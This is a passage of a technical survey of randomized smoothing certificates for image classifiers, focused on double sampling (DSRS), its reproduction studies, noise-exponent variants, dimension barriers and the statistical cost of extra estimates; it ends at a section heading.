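**Integration in one dimension.** The probabilities of the threshold set are integrals over thousands of dimensions, but they reduce to one-dimensional integrals because $P$ and $Q$ are the same in all directions. At a fixed noise length, membership in the set depends only on the angle between the noise and the perturbation. The share of directions in the set is given by the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with both parameters equal to $(d-1)/2$.

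The last step is to average this share over the length. Under $P$, the quantity $\|\varepsilon\|^2/(2\sigma'^2)$ follows a gamma distribution with shape $d/2-k$, so a standard numerical integrator can compute the average. The calculation also requires the distance at which the density takes a given value. Because the density is a power multiplied by an exponential, finding this distance requires the Lambert W function, the inverse of $w\mapsto we^w$.

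To round $\lambda_Q$ down safely, the implementation subtracts the upper end of the search interval for $\lambda_P$ from the lower end of the search interval for the inside threshold. It also enlarges the search intervals if integration error might have excluded the solution. The procedure abstains if the integrator cannot reach its error limit, which never happened in the experiments. Most calculations use logarithms because densities in thousands of dimensions are too small or too large for ordinary floating-point numbers.

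For perturbations measured in other ways, the probabilities may have no such one-dimensional formula. The certifier can then estimate them by random sampling, as Zhang and colleagues did for the discrepancy, but this lowers the overall confidence in Li and colleagues' version from 99.9% to 99.8%.

### Results at equal sample budgets

Li and colleagues compared DSRS with a standard certificate that used all 100,000 votes to estimate $p_A$, using the same networks and the same generalized Gaussian noise for both. They tested 1,000 images from each dataset on networks trained with three methods. Gaussian augmentation trains on noisy images, Consistency also trains the network to give similar outputs on different noisy copies of an image, and SmoothMix is designed to keep the network's confidence well calibrated.

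Training directly on generalized Gaussian noise with a large $k$ worked poorly, so Li and colleagues began with standard Gaussian noise and increased $k$ during training.

The table shows certified accuracy at radius 2.0, reported as the best result across three noise levels, and the average certified radius at $\sigma=1$.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, DSRS | Average radius, standard | Average radius, DSRS |
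|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian augmentation | 25.5% | 34.1% | 1.550 | 1.629 |
| MNIST | Consistency | 35.6% | 41.9% | 1.645 | 1.730 |
| MNIST | SmoothMix | 40.2% | 46.2% | 1.716 | 1.806 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian augmentation | 4.1% | 6.4% | 0.447 | 0.469 |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 13.8% | 15.3% | 0.636 | 0.659 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothMix | 13.9% | 16.1% | 0.676 | 0.712 |
| ImageNet | Gaussian augmentation | 13.7% | 18.7% | 0.677 | 0.750 |
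| ImageNet | Consistency | 19.1% | 22.6% | 0.796 | 0.862 |
| ImageNet | SmoothMix | 10.1% | 12.1% | 0.490 | 0.525 |

The gain was smaller at small radii. With Gaussian augmentation, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose by 0.1 percentage points on MNIST and by 1.4 points on the other two datasets. The average certified radius rose by 4% to 11% across all nine settings. At individual noise levels, DSRS sometimes lowered certified accuracy by 0.1 points at a small radius, which is one image in 1,000.

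For ImageNet, if all 50,000 votes under $P$ went to the top class, the procedure drew the second batch from $P$ instead of $Q$. When $p_A$ is that close to 1, a tighter bound on it usually increases the radius more than votes under $Q$ would. Li and colleagues argue that switching to $P$ in this case keeps the stated confidence. They had no time to include this step for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

DSRS gained far more on ImageNet networks that Salman and colleagues had trained with standard Gaussian noise. When these networks were smoothed with generalized Gaussian noise, DSRS roughly doubled the certified radius. They had the sharp transition from correct to incorrect predictions at a certain noise length. Training with generalized Gaussian noise made the transition more gradual, so $q_A$ added less information. It also improved the standard certificate, so the advantage of DSRS shrank even though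 the networks had become more robust.

These comparisons all hold the smoothing distribution fixed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the standard certificate, with ordinary Gaussian noise and strong training, gave similar or slightly higher certified accuracy than DSRS with generalized Gaussian noise. The second measurement tightens the certificate for a given classifier, but the classifier that benefits from it has lower certified accuracy to begin with. They expect that training methods designed for DSRS could change this.

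### The reproduction study and standard Gaussian noise

Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments with the original code. They ran the main experiments three times, and their results were mostly close to the published ones. For Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=1$, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 was 6.2%, against 6.4% in the original. They lacked the computing power to repeat the ImageNet experiments.

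Their summary states that the CIFAR-10 results were within 1.7 percentage points of the original ones, but their own table contains larger differences. With SmoothMix at $\sigma=0.25$ and radius 0.25, they measured 60.5% instead of 64.7%. The main tables also copy the standard certificate's results from the original paper, so part of the difference between the rows can come from differently trained networks. Additional experiments on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$ provide a better comparison, with new results for both certificates and both kinds of noise. The average certified radii were:

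| Training | Standard Gaussian, standard certificate | Standard Gaussian, DSRS | Generalized Gaussian, standard certificate | Generalized Gaussian, DSRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0.435 | 0.467 |
| Consistency | 0.681 | 0.658 | 0.608 | 0.610 |
| SmoothMix | 0.713 | 0.691 | 0.638 | 0.638 |

Standard Gaussian noise with the standard certificate gave the largest average radius under all three training methods. Generalized Gaussian noise with DSRS gave an average radius 7% to 11% smaller. This supports the caveat in the original paper, and the difference here is more than slight.

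With standard Gaussian noise, double sampling also lowered certified accuracy slightly at most radii. For Consistency, it fell from 31.4% to 30.1% at radius 1.25 in one table, although another table has 30.4% instead of 31.4%. With Gaussian augmentation, it fell from 8.8% to 8.5% at radius 1.5.

Gupta and colleagues varied $k$ on CIFAR-10. The standard certificate gave the larger average radius from $k=0$ up to about $d/2-15$, and DSRS did so for larger $k$. They conclude that DSRS suits Gaussian distributions with higher variance, since $\sigma'$ increases with $k$. But $\sigma'$ increases to keep the mean squared length of the noise constant. Increasing $k$ instead makes the length vary more. Its standard deviation is 1.3% of $\sigma\sqrt d$ at $k=0$ and about 13% at $k=d/2-15$.

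This also explains why a $Q$ with a different variance doesn't help with standard Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$, nearly all noise vectors from $P$ have lengths between 26.7 and 28.8. A Gaussian $Q$ with $\sigma=0.4$ produces lengths between about 21.3 and 23.0, so the two ranges don't overlap. A perturbation of length 1 or 2 hardly changes the lengths under $P$. The votes under $Q$ therefore come from a region that has almost no effect on the smoothed prediction before or after the attack, and they cannot rule out the flat boundary even if they all go to the top class.

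To use these votes, the certifier still has to split its sample budget and failure probability, which lowers the maximum radius at $\sigma=0.5$ from 1.91 to 1.81. If about a fifth of the images are at this maximum, the average radius falls by 0.02, close to the measured losses of 0.023 for Consistency and 0.022 for SmoothMix. With Gaussian augmentation, fewer than 9% of images reached radius 1.5, and the loss was only 0.007.

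The lower maximum probably also reduced the gains with generalized Gaussian noise. One network was trained first with interpolated adversarial training, which uses blends of training images, and then with Consistency training. DSRS raised its certified accuracy by up to 3.4 points at radii up to 1.5, which should have added about 0.025 to the average radius. The measured increase was only 0.010, so DSRS must have lowered certified accuracy at larger radii, where nearly unanimous votes determine the result. The safeguard from the ImageNet experiments addresses this problem.

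Gupta and colleagues also varied the number of samples. The average radius increased up to about 10,000 samples and then changed little. They had expected a second distribution to benefit more from additional samples. In the original experiment on ImageNet networks with sharp transitions, the DSRS radius continued to increase with several hundred thousand samples, possibly because $q_A$ on those networks is very close to 1, where more samples substantially improve the bound.

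### Changing the exponent of the noise

Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, replaced the square in the noise density with an arbitrary exponent $\eta$. This gives two families:

$$\text{exponential standard Gaussian: }\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\varepsilon\|^\eta}{2\sigma_s^\eta}\right),\qquad
\text{exponential general Gaussian: }\|\varepsilon\|^{-2k}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\varepsilon\|^\eta}{2\sigma_g^\eta}\right).$$

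The constants $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_g$ keep the mean squared length at $\sigma^2d$. At $\eta=2$, the first family contains the standard Gaussian and the second contains the generalized Gaussian that Li and colleagues used. Shu and colleagues kept the base classifiers fixed and used a truncated version of the smoothing distribution as $Q$. They had trained all of the classifiers on generalized Gaussian noise with $\eta=2$. The certified accuracies with DSRS at radius 2.0 were:

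| Smoothing distribution | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| General, $\eta=0.25$ | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| General, $\eta=0.5$ | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| General, $\eta=1$ | 4.2% | 13.1% |
| General, $\eta=2$ (generalized Gaussian) | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| General, $\eta=4$ | 6.5% | 20.2% |
| General, $\eta=8$ | 6.6% | 20.7% |
| Standard, $\eta=2$ (standard Gaussian) | 6.8% | 21.5% |

In the standard family, the exponent $\eta$ made almost no difference, with values from 1 to 8 giving 6.7% to 6.9% on CIFAR-10 and 21.5% or 21.6% on ImageNet. Shu and colleagues also derive an approximate formula for the standard certificate with this noise, which approaches $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ as the dimension increases, whatever the exponent. In high dimensions, noise vectors from all of these distributions have nearly the same length, so the distributions are almost the same in practice.

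In the general family, a higher exponent increased certified accuracy. The largest improvement over $\eta=2$ was on ImageNet at radius 3.25, where accuracy rose from 2.2% to 8.6% at $\eta=8$. Shu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the base classifier being right more often under the noise and to the same measured probabilities giving a larger radius.

The advantage of DSRS over the standard certificate shrank as the exponent increased, possibly because the noise lengths varied less. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the length falls from 20% of $\sigma\sqrt d$ at $\eta=2$ to 11% at $\eta=8$. The noise becomes more like the standard Gaussian, with fewer very long vectors to cause misclassification and less contrast between lengths for $q_A$ to measure. Shu and colleagues suspect that the standard Gaussian results are an upper limit for the general family, and no exponent they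 tested gave better results at radius 2.0.

If a network made no errors on sufficiently short noise, they calculate that exponents below 2 would increase the guaranteed radius for most of the values of $k$ they considered. Their experiments show the reverse on real networks, which make some errors even on short noise. An exponent of 0.25, which gives the widest range of noise lengths, had the lowest certified accuracy at every radius where the results differed.

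## How much further noise distributions could tighten a certificate

Double sampling with one additional distribution raised certified accuracy by a few percentage points. In theory, additional distributions could tighten the certificate much more, especially for high-dimensional inputs, where the standard certificate is weakest.

### The dimension barrier

Many attacks limit the largest change to any one coordinate ($\ell_\infty$). Against such attacks, a Euclidean radius $R$ guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only $R/\sqrt d$.

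Euclidean radii don't grow with the input dimension $d$ to compensate. Li and colleagues compared networks for ImageNet and TinyImageNet, which has smaller images of the same kind, at $\sigma=0.5$ and found nearly the same distribution of $p_A$ on both. Since $\sigma$ and $p_A$ determine the standard Euclidean radius, the $\ell_\infty$ radius derived from it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$.

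A Euclidean radius of 1.0 protects a CIFAR-10 image against changes of 4.6 brightness levels out of 255 in every coordinate. For a 224×224 ImageNet image, which has 150,528 coordinates, the same radius protects against changes of only 0.66 levels. Certifying 8 levels on ImageNet would take a Euclidean radius of 12.2. At $\sigma=1$, that radius would require about $3\times10^{34}$ unanimous votes.

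Several papers prove versions of this barrier. As Ettedgui and colleagues recount, Avrim Blum and co-authors showed that certifying high-dimensional images can require noise so strong that the classifier becomes trivial. Aounon Kumar and co-authors showed that, for certain noise distributions, the largest certifiable $\ell_p$ radius shrinks as $1/d^{1/2-1/p}$. Other papers extended this result to wider families of noise.

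The standard certificate is tight, so no certificate based on $p_A$ alone can avoid the barrier with Gaussian noise. The worst case for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations is a flat boundary perpendicular to $(1,\dots,1)$, but a particular network may be more robust. Ettedgui and colleagues therefore argue that the barrier comes from how little information certificates use and may not be inherent to smoothing.

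### The gap for cone-shaped boundaries

To support this argument, they calculate the gap between the perfect certificate and a single-noise certificate, which uses $p_A$ alone. The smoothing noise is uniform on a ball of radius $r$ around the input. The base classifier returns the other class inside a cone with its tip at the input, and the top class everywhere else. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the cone's axis and its side, so a small $\theta$ gives a sharply curved boundary and $\theta = 90°$ gives a flat one.

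The most damaging perturbation of length $\epsilon$ points along the axis and shifts the ball, which loses one crescent and gains another. The single-noise certificate counts every lost point as the top class and every gained point as the other class. But the gained points outside the cone also belong to the top class, and their share of the ball is the gap.

Narrowing the cone leaves more of the new crescent outside it, so the gap grows with curvature. It is zero at $\theta=\arccos(\epsilon/2r)$, which is 87° when $\epsilon$ is a tenth of $r$. When the cone closes completely, the gap reaches

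$$1-I_{1-(\epsilon/2r)^2}\!\left(\tfrac{d+1}{2},\tfrac12\right),$$

where $I$ is the regularized incomplete beta function. This tends to 1 as the dimension increases. For $\epsilon=r/10$ and a closed cone, the lower bounds on the top class's probability are:

| Dimensions | Perfect certificate | Single-noise certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 1 | 0.006 |

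When the cone is closed, the base classifier returns the top class everywhere, so no attack can succeed, but the single-noise certificate guarantees almost nothing. The same limit holds for a wedge between two planes. In simulations by Ettedgui and colleagues, the gap in high dimensions was large at almost every angle.

The growth with dimension depends on keeping $\epsilon$ at a fixed fraction of $r$. If $r$ instead grows with $\sqrt d$, which keeps the noise per pixel constant, the gap for a given $\epsilon$ and a closed cone stays about the same.

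The result also depends on the uniform noise, which never reaches points outside the ball. With Gaussian noise and a closed cone, $p_A$ is 1 and the exact standard radius is infinite, so there is no gap. For an open cone in high dimensions, the true radius is approximately $\sigma\sqrt d/\tan\theta$, and the exact standard radius is

$$\sigma\sqrt{d\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\tan^2\theta}\right)}.$$

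The standard certificate recovers 83% of the true radius for a 45° cone and 33% for a 10° cone. Curvature still widens the gap, but both radii grow with $\sqrt d$. The difficulty is in the sampling, because $p_A$ for a 45° cone on CIFAR-10 differs from 1 by less than $10^{-460}$, while 100,000 votes can't certify more than $3.81\sigma$.

### Evidence from CIFAR-10

Nobody can compute the perfect certificate for a real network, so Ettedgui and colleagues test indirectly whether a single-noise certificate falls short of it. In the worst case they consider for uniform noise, the base classifier returns the top class only inside the ball from which the noise is drawn. Drawing the noise from a larger ball must then lower the top class's probability. If the probability rises instead, they conclude that the single-noise certificate is suboptimal.

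In tests on three CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise of radius 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, increasing each radius by 0.05 raised the probability for nearly half of the correctly classified images.

The test detects a gap but doesn't measure its size. It is also not quite conclusive, because the single-noise certificate can be exact for other classifiers too. Such a classifier may return the top class in places outside the ball that the perturbed noise doesn't reach, and its top-class probability can then rise with the radius.

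### Approaching the perfect certificate

With enough additional distributions, a certificate can come as close to the perfect one as desired. Ettedgui and colleagues prove this for smoothing noise that is uniform on a cube:

1. Divide the region that the original and perturbed noise can reach into small cells.
2. Measure the top class's probability under uniform noise on each cell. If it is exactly 1, the whole cell belongs to the top class, apart from a set of zero volume.
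3. Count these cells as the top class and all others as the other class. This can only understate the top class, so it gives a valid lower bound after any perturbation.
4. Make the cells smaller. The bound loses only the parts of the top class that share a cell with the boundary, and their total volume shrinks to zero.

Each cell has its own noise distribution, and $m$ cells per coordinate make $m^d$ cells in total. Even two per coordinate would make about $10^{925}$ cells for a CIFAR-10 image, and this grid would still be far too coarse. The diagonal of each cell is about 55 times its side, so a boundary that isn't aligned with the grid could cut nearly every cell that matters.

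Ettedgui and colleagues don't show that the exponential number used in this proof is necessary, but they do show that prior knowledge of the boundary can reduce it drastically. If the certifier knows that the boundary is a cone with its tip at the input, two uniform distributions on balls of different sizes determine $\theta$ and therefore the perfect certificate. If the tip is away from the input, the certifier can first find its distance by enlarging the ball until the top class's probability drops below 1.

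These measurements would be hard to make. In 3,072 dimensions, a cone with $\theta=85°$ contains only about $7\times10^{-7}$ of a ball centered on its tip, and one with $\theta=60°$ contains less than $10^{-190}$, so no feasible number of votes could distinguish the latter from no cone. The guarantee also fails if the boundary isn't a cone.

Many neural networks have piecewise linear boundaries, and Ettedgui and colleagues conjecture that uniform noise on a few balls of different sizes might be enough to map where the linear pieces meet. They show that uniform distributions simplify the search for multipliers. Each density is constant on its ball and zero elsewhere, so $n$ distributions allow at most $2^n$ different threshold sets. They don't compute a certificate from several distributions for a real network.

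### One ideal distribution

For binary classification, a single additional distribution $Q$ can be enough to give the perfect certificate. Li and colleagues prove that DSRS achieves this if the smoothing distribution $P$ has positive density everywhere and $Q$ covers exactly the region where the base classifier returns the top class.

Under this $Q$, every vote goes to the top class, so $q_A=1$. The top class therefore occupies at least the region covered by $Q$. This region's known probability under $P$ equals $p_A$, so the top class has no probability anywhere else, and only the actual base classifier fits both measurements. With $c$ classes, the same argument uses $c-1$ additional distributions.

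In the interval example, the standard radius was only 2.33. Let $Q$ be the smoothing noise with the interval removed. If $q_A=1$ and $p_A=0.99$ are known exactly, the certified radius is infinite, which matches the true radius. With 50,000 unanimous votes under $Q$ in place of the exact $q_A$, the certified radius is about 3.6.

The certifier can sample from such a $Q$ without knowing the region, by keeping only the noisy copies that the base classifier assigns to the top class. But computing the certificate also requires the density of $Q$ at every point, and anyone who knew that density would know the region and could compute the perfect certificate directly.

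### A radius that grows with dimension

A more realistic $Q$ covers only part of the top class's region. Under Li and colleagues' concentration assumption, the base classifier errs with probability zero on noise vectors shorter than a cutoff $T$, chosen so that a fixed share $P_{\mathrm{con}}$ of standard Gaussian noise is shorter than $T$. In high dimensions, $T$ is close to $\sigma\sqrt d$ for any fixed share.

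Let $P$ be generalized Gaussian noise with $d-2k$ at most 30, and let $Q$ be the same noise truncated at $T$. Li and colleagues prove that, in sufficiently high dimensions, the exact DSRS radius is at least

$$0.02\,\sigma\sqrt d.$$

This formula gives $1.1\sigma$ for CIFAR-10 and $7.8\sigma$ for ImageNet. The corresponding $\ell_\infty$ radius is $0.02\sigma$ in any dimension, or about 2.6 brightness levels at $\sigma=0.5$. No certificate could grow faster than $\sqrt d$ for images, because two images with values between 0 and 1 are at most $\sqrt d$ apart.

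The proof has four steps:

1. By assumption, $q_A=1$.
2. Ignore $p_A$. The worst base classifier then returns the top class inside the ball of radius $T$ and nowhere else. The smoothed prediction is safe as long as at least half of the perturbed noise stays inside the ball.
3. The squared length of generalized Gaussian noise has a mean of $\sigma^2d$, which is close to $T^2$. Its distribution is skewed, with a few very long vectors raising the mean, so more than half of the vectors are shorter than $T$. Even at $d-2k=30$, the least favorable case, 50.3% have a squared length below 98% of the mean.
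4. In high dimensions, a perturbation is nearly perpendicular to most noise vectors, so it adds little more than its own squared length to theirs. A perturbation of length $0.02\sigma\sqrt d$ adds 0.04% of $\sigma^2d$, which is too little to push these vectors out of the ball.

The constant 0.02 is very cautious. In the limit of high dimension, the perturbation can grow until the median squared length reaches $T^2$, so the radius from step 2 is

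$$\sigma\sqrt d\,\sqrt{1-\frac{\text{median squared noise length}}{\text{mean squared noise length}}}.$$

The constant is then 0.23 for $d-2k=12$, the value in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and 0.29 for $d-2k=8$, the value for ImageNet.

CIFAR-10's dimension is not "sufficiently high", because the estimates in the proof require $d$ to be at least 25,000 and at least $20{,}000/P_{\mathrm{con}}$. But the bound can still hold in lower dimensions. For CIFAR-10 with $P_{\mathrm{con}}=1/2$ and $d-2k=12$, calculating the probability in step 2 directly gives a radius of about $13\sigma$.

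### Why standard Gaussian noise cannot match this rate

With standard Gaussian noise, the same assumption doesn't guarantee a radius proportional to $\sqrt d$, whatever the certifier measures. Li and colleagues prove this with a base classifier that is correct inside the ball of radius $T$ and wrong outside it.

The squared length of Gaussian noise typically varies by only about $\sigma^2\sqrt{2d}$ around its mean, but a perturbation of length $c\sqrt d$ adds $c^2d$. For any fixed $c$, the perturbation pushes nearly all the noise out of the ball once $d$ is large enough, so the smoothed prediction actually changes. The limit in this case comes from smoothing with Gaussian noise, so more information cannot remove it.

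If the ball contains 60% of the noise, the true radius grows only with the fourth root of $d$, reaching about $4.5\sigma$ for CIFAR-10 and $11.8\sigma$ for ImageNet. The standard certificate gives $0.25\sigma$ for both. Gaussian noise truncated at $T$ is the ideal $Q$ for this classifier, so DSRS would certify the full radius with exact statistics.

### Testing the concentration assumption

Li and colleagues don't report what percentage of inputs satisfy the assumption, but they conclude from their ImageNet test of errors at different noise lengths that "a significant portion" may. However, even the test's best possible result at a given length, 1,000 correct answers, is consistent with an error rate of up to 0.7% at 99.9% confidence.

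Taken literally, the assumption is almost impossible to satisfy. At $\sigma=0.5$, the cutoff $T$ is about half of $\sqrt d$, and a uniformly gray image lies within this distance of essentially every image. Two images of different classes therefore cannot both satisfy the assumption, unless they are a nearly pure black-and-white image and its negative. Otherwise, the base classifier would have to assign the same neighborhood of the gray image to both classes. In general, two images of different classes that both satisfy it must be at least $2T$ apart, a root-mean-square difference of about $2\sigma$ per coordinate.

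The relevant case for real networks is therefore one where errors on short noise are rare but possible. Li and colleagues simulated this by letting the error rate inside the ball shrink with the dimension $d$ as $e^{-d^a}$, with $a$ between 0.1 and 0.5. The DSRS radius still grew approximately in proportion to $d^{a/1.18}$, although they had to extrapolate for large $d$ because of limited floating-point precision.

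The radius can't keep growing at this rate indefinitely. If all the errors lie at the far end of the ball in the direction of the perturbation, a perturbation of about $\sigma\sqrt{2d^a}$ is enough to change the prediction, so the radius can grow no faster than $d^{a/2}$. The simulated error rates are also extremely low. At $a=0.3$, an ImageNet classifier could be wrong on only about $3\times10^{-16}$ of the short noise.

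### How sampling error suppresses the growth

Votes cannot confirm error rates this low. In another simulation, Li and colleagues set $p_A=0.6$ and $P_{\mathrm{con}}=0.5$, and replaced $q_A=1$ with the lower bound that a given number of unanimous votes supports. The DSRS radius quickly stopped growing with dimension, but it stayed above the standard radius, and the gap widened with more votes.

With $N$ unanimous votes under $Q$ and 99.9% confidence, up to about $6.9/N$ of the short noise could still produce errors, and the certificate must allow for the worst placement of those errors. If the network is wrong on longer noise, certifying $7.8\sigma$ on ImageNet would therefore take more than $10^{15}$ votes. With the 50,000 votes that DSRS uses, the radius for such a network cannot exceed about $3.6\sigma$ in any dimension. The $1.1\sigma$ radius for CIFAR-10 is below this limit.

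### Sharper constants from other noise

The constant in front of $\sigma\sqrt d$ also depends on the exponent $\eta$ in the noise density. Shu and colleagues extend the theorem from generalized Gaussian noise, where $\eta=2$, to $\eta=1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots,\tfrac1{50}$. They prove the same $0.02\sigma\sqrt d$ guarantee for all of these exponents.

They then search numerically for the largest constant that satisfies the condition in step 2. It increases as $\eta$ decreases for every $d-2k$ from 2 to 30. A smaller exponent makes the distribution of noise lengths more skewed, which lowers the median relative to the mean. The limiting formula above gives these constants:

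| Exponent $\eta$ | $d-2k=12$ (CIFAR-10) | $d-2k=8$ (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 8 | none | none |

Shu and colleagues also state the concentration assumption in terms of noise with exponent $\eta$ and obtain a radius that grows as $d^{1/\eta}$. They find that this bound is fundamentally equivalent to the $\sqrt d$ bound, even though $d^{1/\eta}$ grows faster than $\sqrt d$ when $\eta<2$.

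At $\eta=8$, the median squared length exceeds the mean, so more than half of the noise falls outside the ball. A base classifier that was right only inside the ball would lose the vote even without an attack. In the experiments, the networks were sometimes right even when the noise vector was long, and $\eta=8$ did best among the generalized distributions.

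## The cost of estimating additional statistics

Adding a statistic to a finite-sample certificate loosens the confidence bounds on the others, because all the bounds share one sample budget and one failure probability.

### Splitting the sample budget

Under Gaussian noise, the even split that DSRS uses changes the standard radius as follows:

| Observed share of the top class | 100,000 votes at 0.001 | 50,000 votes at 0.0005 | Loss |
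|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $0.241\sigma$ | $0.235\sigma$ | $0.006\sigma$ (2.6%) |
| 0.99 | $2.29\sigma$ | $2.27\sigma$ | $0.02\sigma$ (0.8%) |
| 0.999 | $3.00\sigma$ | $2.96\sigma$ | $0.04\sigma$ (1.5%) |
| 1 | $3.81\sigma$ | $3.61\sigma$ | $0.20\sigma$ (5.2%) |

The second measurement helps only if it adds more than the amount in the last column. That amount is small at a share of 0.99 and ten times larger for an input with unanimous votes.

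Most of the loss comes from the smaller number of votes. With unanimous votes, halving the sample size alone lowers the radius to $3.64\sigma$, while halving the failure probability alone lowers it only to $3.79\sigma$. The union bound, which adds the two failure probabilities, is only slightly conservative. Because the batches are independent, each interval could fail with probability 0.00050013 instead of 0.0005 at the same overall confidence.

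The best split of votes and failure probability between $p_A$ and $q_A$ depends on the input. Giving $p_A$ the larger share protects the standard radius but loosens the bound on $q_A$. Suppose the certifier uses 80,000 votes and a failure probability of 0.0009 for $p_A$, and the rest for $q_A$. Compared with an even split, this raises the cap for unanimous votes from $3.61\sigma$ to $3.75\sigma$. But for the two-length classifier that is always right on short noise and right on 20% of long noise, the sampled radius falls from $1.29\sigma$ to $1.16\sigma$, because 20,000 unanimous votes allow an error rate on short noise three times as high as 50,000 do.

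Adding more noise distributions lowers the cap on the certified radius further. If a certifier splits its samples and allowed failure probability evenly among five distributions, including $P$, the cap is $3.34\sigma$, and with ten it is $3.11\sigma$. A certificate that uses many distributions to map the decision boundary therefore loses a good deal of radius on the easiest inputs.

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues avoid the loss on these inputs by drawing the second batch from $P$ whenever the first is unanimous. They justify this by noting that requiring a unanimous first half can only make a misleadingly high total count less likely. This argument covers only the fallback bound. The votes decide which route an input takes, and the double-sampling route can fail too, so adding the two failure probabilities gives an overall bound of 0.002 instead of 0.001. Allowing each route a failure probability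 of 0.0005 would restore the stated confidence and lower the cap only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.79\sigma$.

### Intervals for different statistics

The choice of confidence bound can matter as much as the number of samples. The table gives the margin between the observed value and the bound for 100,000 samples and $\alpha=0.001$. The rows for means assume outcomes of 0 or 1, which have the largest possible variance for a given mean.

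| Method | Suited to | Observed 0.5 | Observed 0.99 | Observed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | one proportion | 0.0049 | 0.0010 | 0.00007 |
| DKW band | a whole CDF | 0.0062 | 0.0062 | 0.0062 |
| Hoeffding | the mean of bounded scores | 0.0059 | 0.0059 | 0.0059 |
| Empirical Bernstein | the mean of low-variance scores | 0.0063 | 0.0014 | 0.00018 |

The four methods hardly differ when the proportion is near 1/2, but they differ by a factor of almost 90 when it is near 1, which is where large radii come from. Clopper-Pearson is the best of the four whenever the statistic is a single yes-or-no proportion.

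To bound a score distribution, one can use either the DKW band or separate Clopper-Pearson bounds at thresholds fixed in advance. The DKW band becomes narrower at about 20 thresholds for a proportion near 1/2, but for a proportion of 0.99 the Clopper-Pearson bounds stay narrower for any practical number of thresholds. Other bands, such as those based on the Berk-Jones test, cover the whole CDF but narrow toward its ends, so they would suit certification better than a band of constant width.

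For means, whether Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein gives the smaller margin depends on the sample size and the variance of the scores, which is at most 0.25. Bernstein gives the smaller margin if the variance is below about 0.21 with 100,000 samples, below 0.11 with 1,000, and below 0.0003 with 100, so Hoeffding is almost always better with 100 samples. The threshold falls because the second term of the Bernstein margin, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, is large when $n$ is small.

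### Using the same votes twice

Estimating the vote counts of the other classes and the score distribution takes no extra queries. Estimating $q_A$ can also take none when $Q$ is $P$ truncated to a ball, because the noise vectors from $P$ that fall inside the ball already follow $Q$. Li and colleagues still draw a separate batch from $Q$. They choose the cutoff $T$ using the votes in the first batch, so adding those votes to the estimate of $q_A$ would require correcting for that choice.

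With a cutoff fixed in advance, one batch is enough. Let $c$ be the share of noise from $P$ that is shorter than $T$, which the certifier can calculate exactly. Let $u$ be the top class's share on short noise, which equals $q_A$, and $v$ its share on long noise. Then

$$p_A = c\,u+(1-c)\,v.$$

Given the number of short noise vectors, the vote counts on short and long noise are independent. The certifier can therefore compute separate Clopper-Pearson bounds for $u$ and $v$, each with failure probability $\alpha/2$. Together, these bounds form a joint confidence region for $p_A$ and $q_A$.

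This region needs only lower bounds on $u$ and $v$. Multiplying a candidate classifier's values inside the ball by a constant below 1 lowers $u$, its share on short noise, leaves $v$ unchanged, and cannot raise its probability after the shift. The guarantee therefore never falls as $u$ or $v$ rises, so the worst case lies at the two lower bounds. This does not hold for $p_A$ and $q_A$, so DSRS has to search its rectangle of possible values for the worst pair.

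In the two-length example, with 100,000 votes under $P$, reuse raises the radius only from $1.29\sigma$ to $1.31\sigma$ for the classifier that is always right on short noise. Reuse helps mainly at the cap. All 100,000 votes still count toward $p_A$, so the certifier can add a third bound, on $p_A$, and divide $\alpha$ among the three. Under Gaussian noise, the cap is then $3.77\sigma$, compared with $3.61\sigma$ for separate batches. On inputs at the cap, a second measurement would have to add only $0.04\sigma$ to make up for the loss in radius.

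The certifier may also want to choose $T$ after seeing the votes. One solution is to choose it from a small pilot batch, as Cohen and colleagues do for the top class. Another is to cover every cutoff at once by recording, for each noisy copy, the length of the noise if the vote is right and infinity if it is wrong. The CDF of this quantity at $T$ is the probability that the noise is shorter than $T$ and the vote is right, so the DKW band holds for all cutoffs together. But the band's constant width makes it loose here. If half of the noise is shorter than $T$ and every vote is right, the band still allows errors on 1.2% of that noise, while the Clopper-Pearson bound for a fixed cutoff allows 0.015%.

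To reuse the votes under $P$ when $Q$ has a different variance, one weights each vote by the density ratio $q/p$. For the CIFAR-10 noise in the DSRS experiments, the weight can be as high as 14.6. If all 100,000 votes under $P$ go to the top class, the upper bound on the share of noise from $P$ that produces errors is 0.0076%, with a failure probability of 0.0005. In the worst case these errors carry the highest weight, so $q_A$ could be as low as 0.9989. A fresh batch of 50,000 unanimous votes from $Q$ gives a lower bound of 0.99985. For standard Gaussian noise in 3,072 dimensions, the largest weight is $1.25^{3072}$, so the worst-case calculation gives no useful bound.

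The gradient of the smoothed probability, which *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* uses alongside $p_A$, is also estimated from the votes under $P$ and their noise vectors. It needs no extra queries of its own, but a useful estimate may require too large a batch. The gradient is harder to estimate than a vote share because it has one component for every input coordinate, and the errors in all of them contribute to its estimated length. Li and colleagues say that using the gradient's magnitude improves the certificate only relatively marginally and requires many samples. To their knowledge, no earlier certificate with added information was visibly better than the standard one for Euclidean perturbations at 100,000 samples. They report that DSRS did better than these certificates in their own comparison.

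### Stopping early

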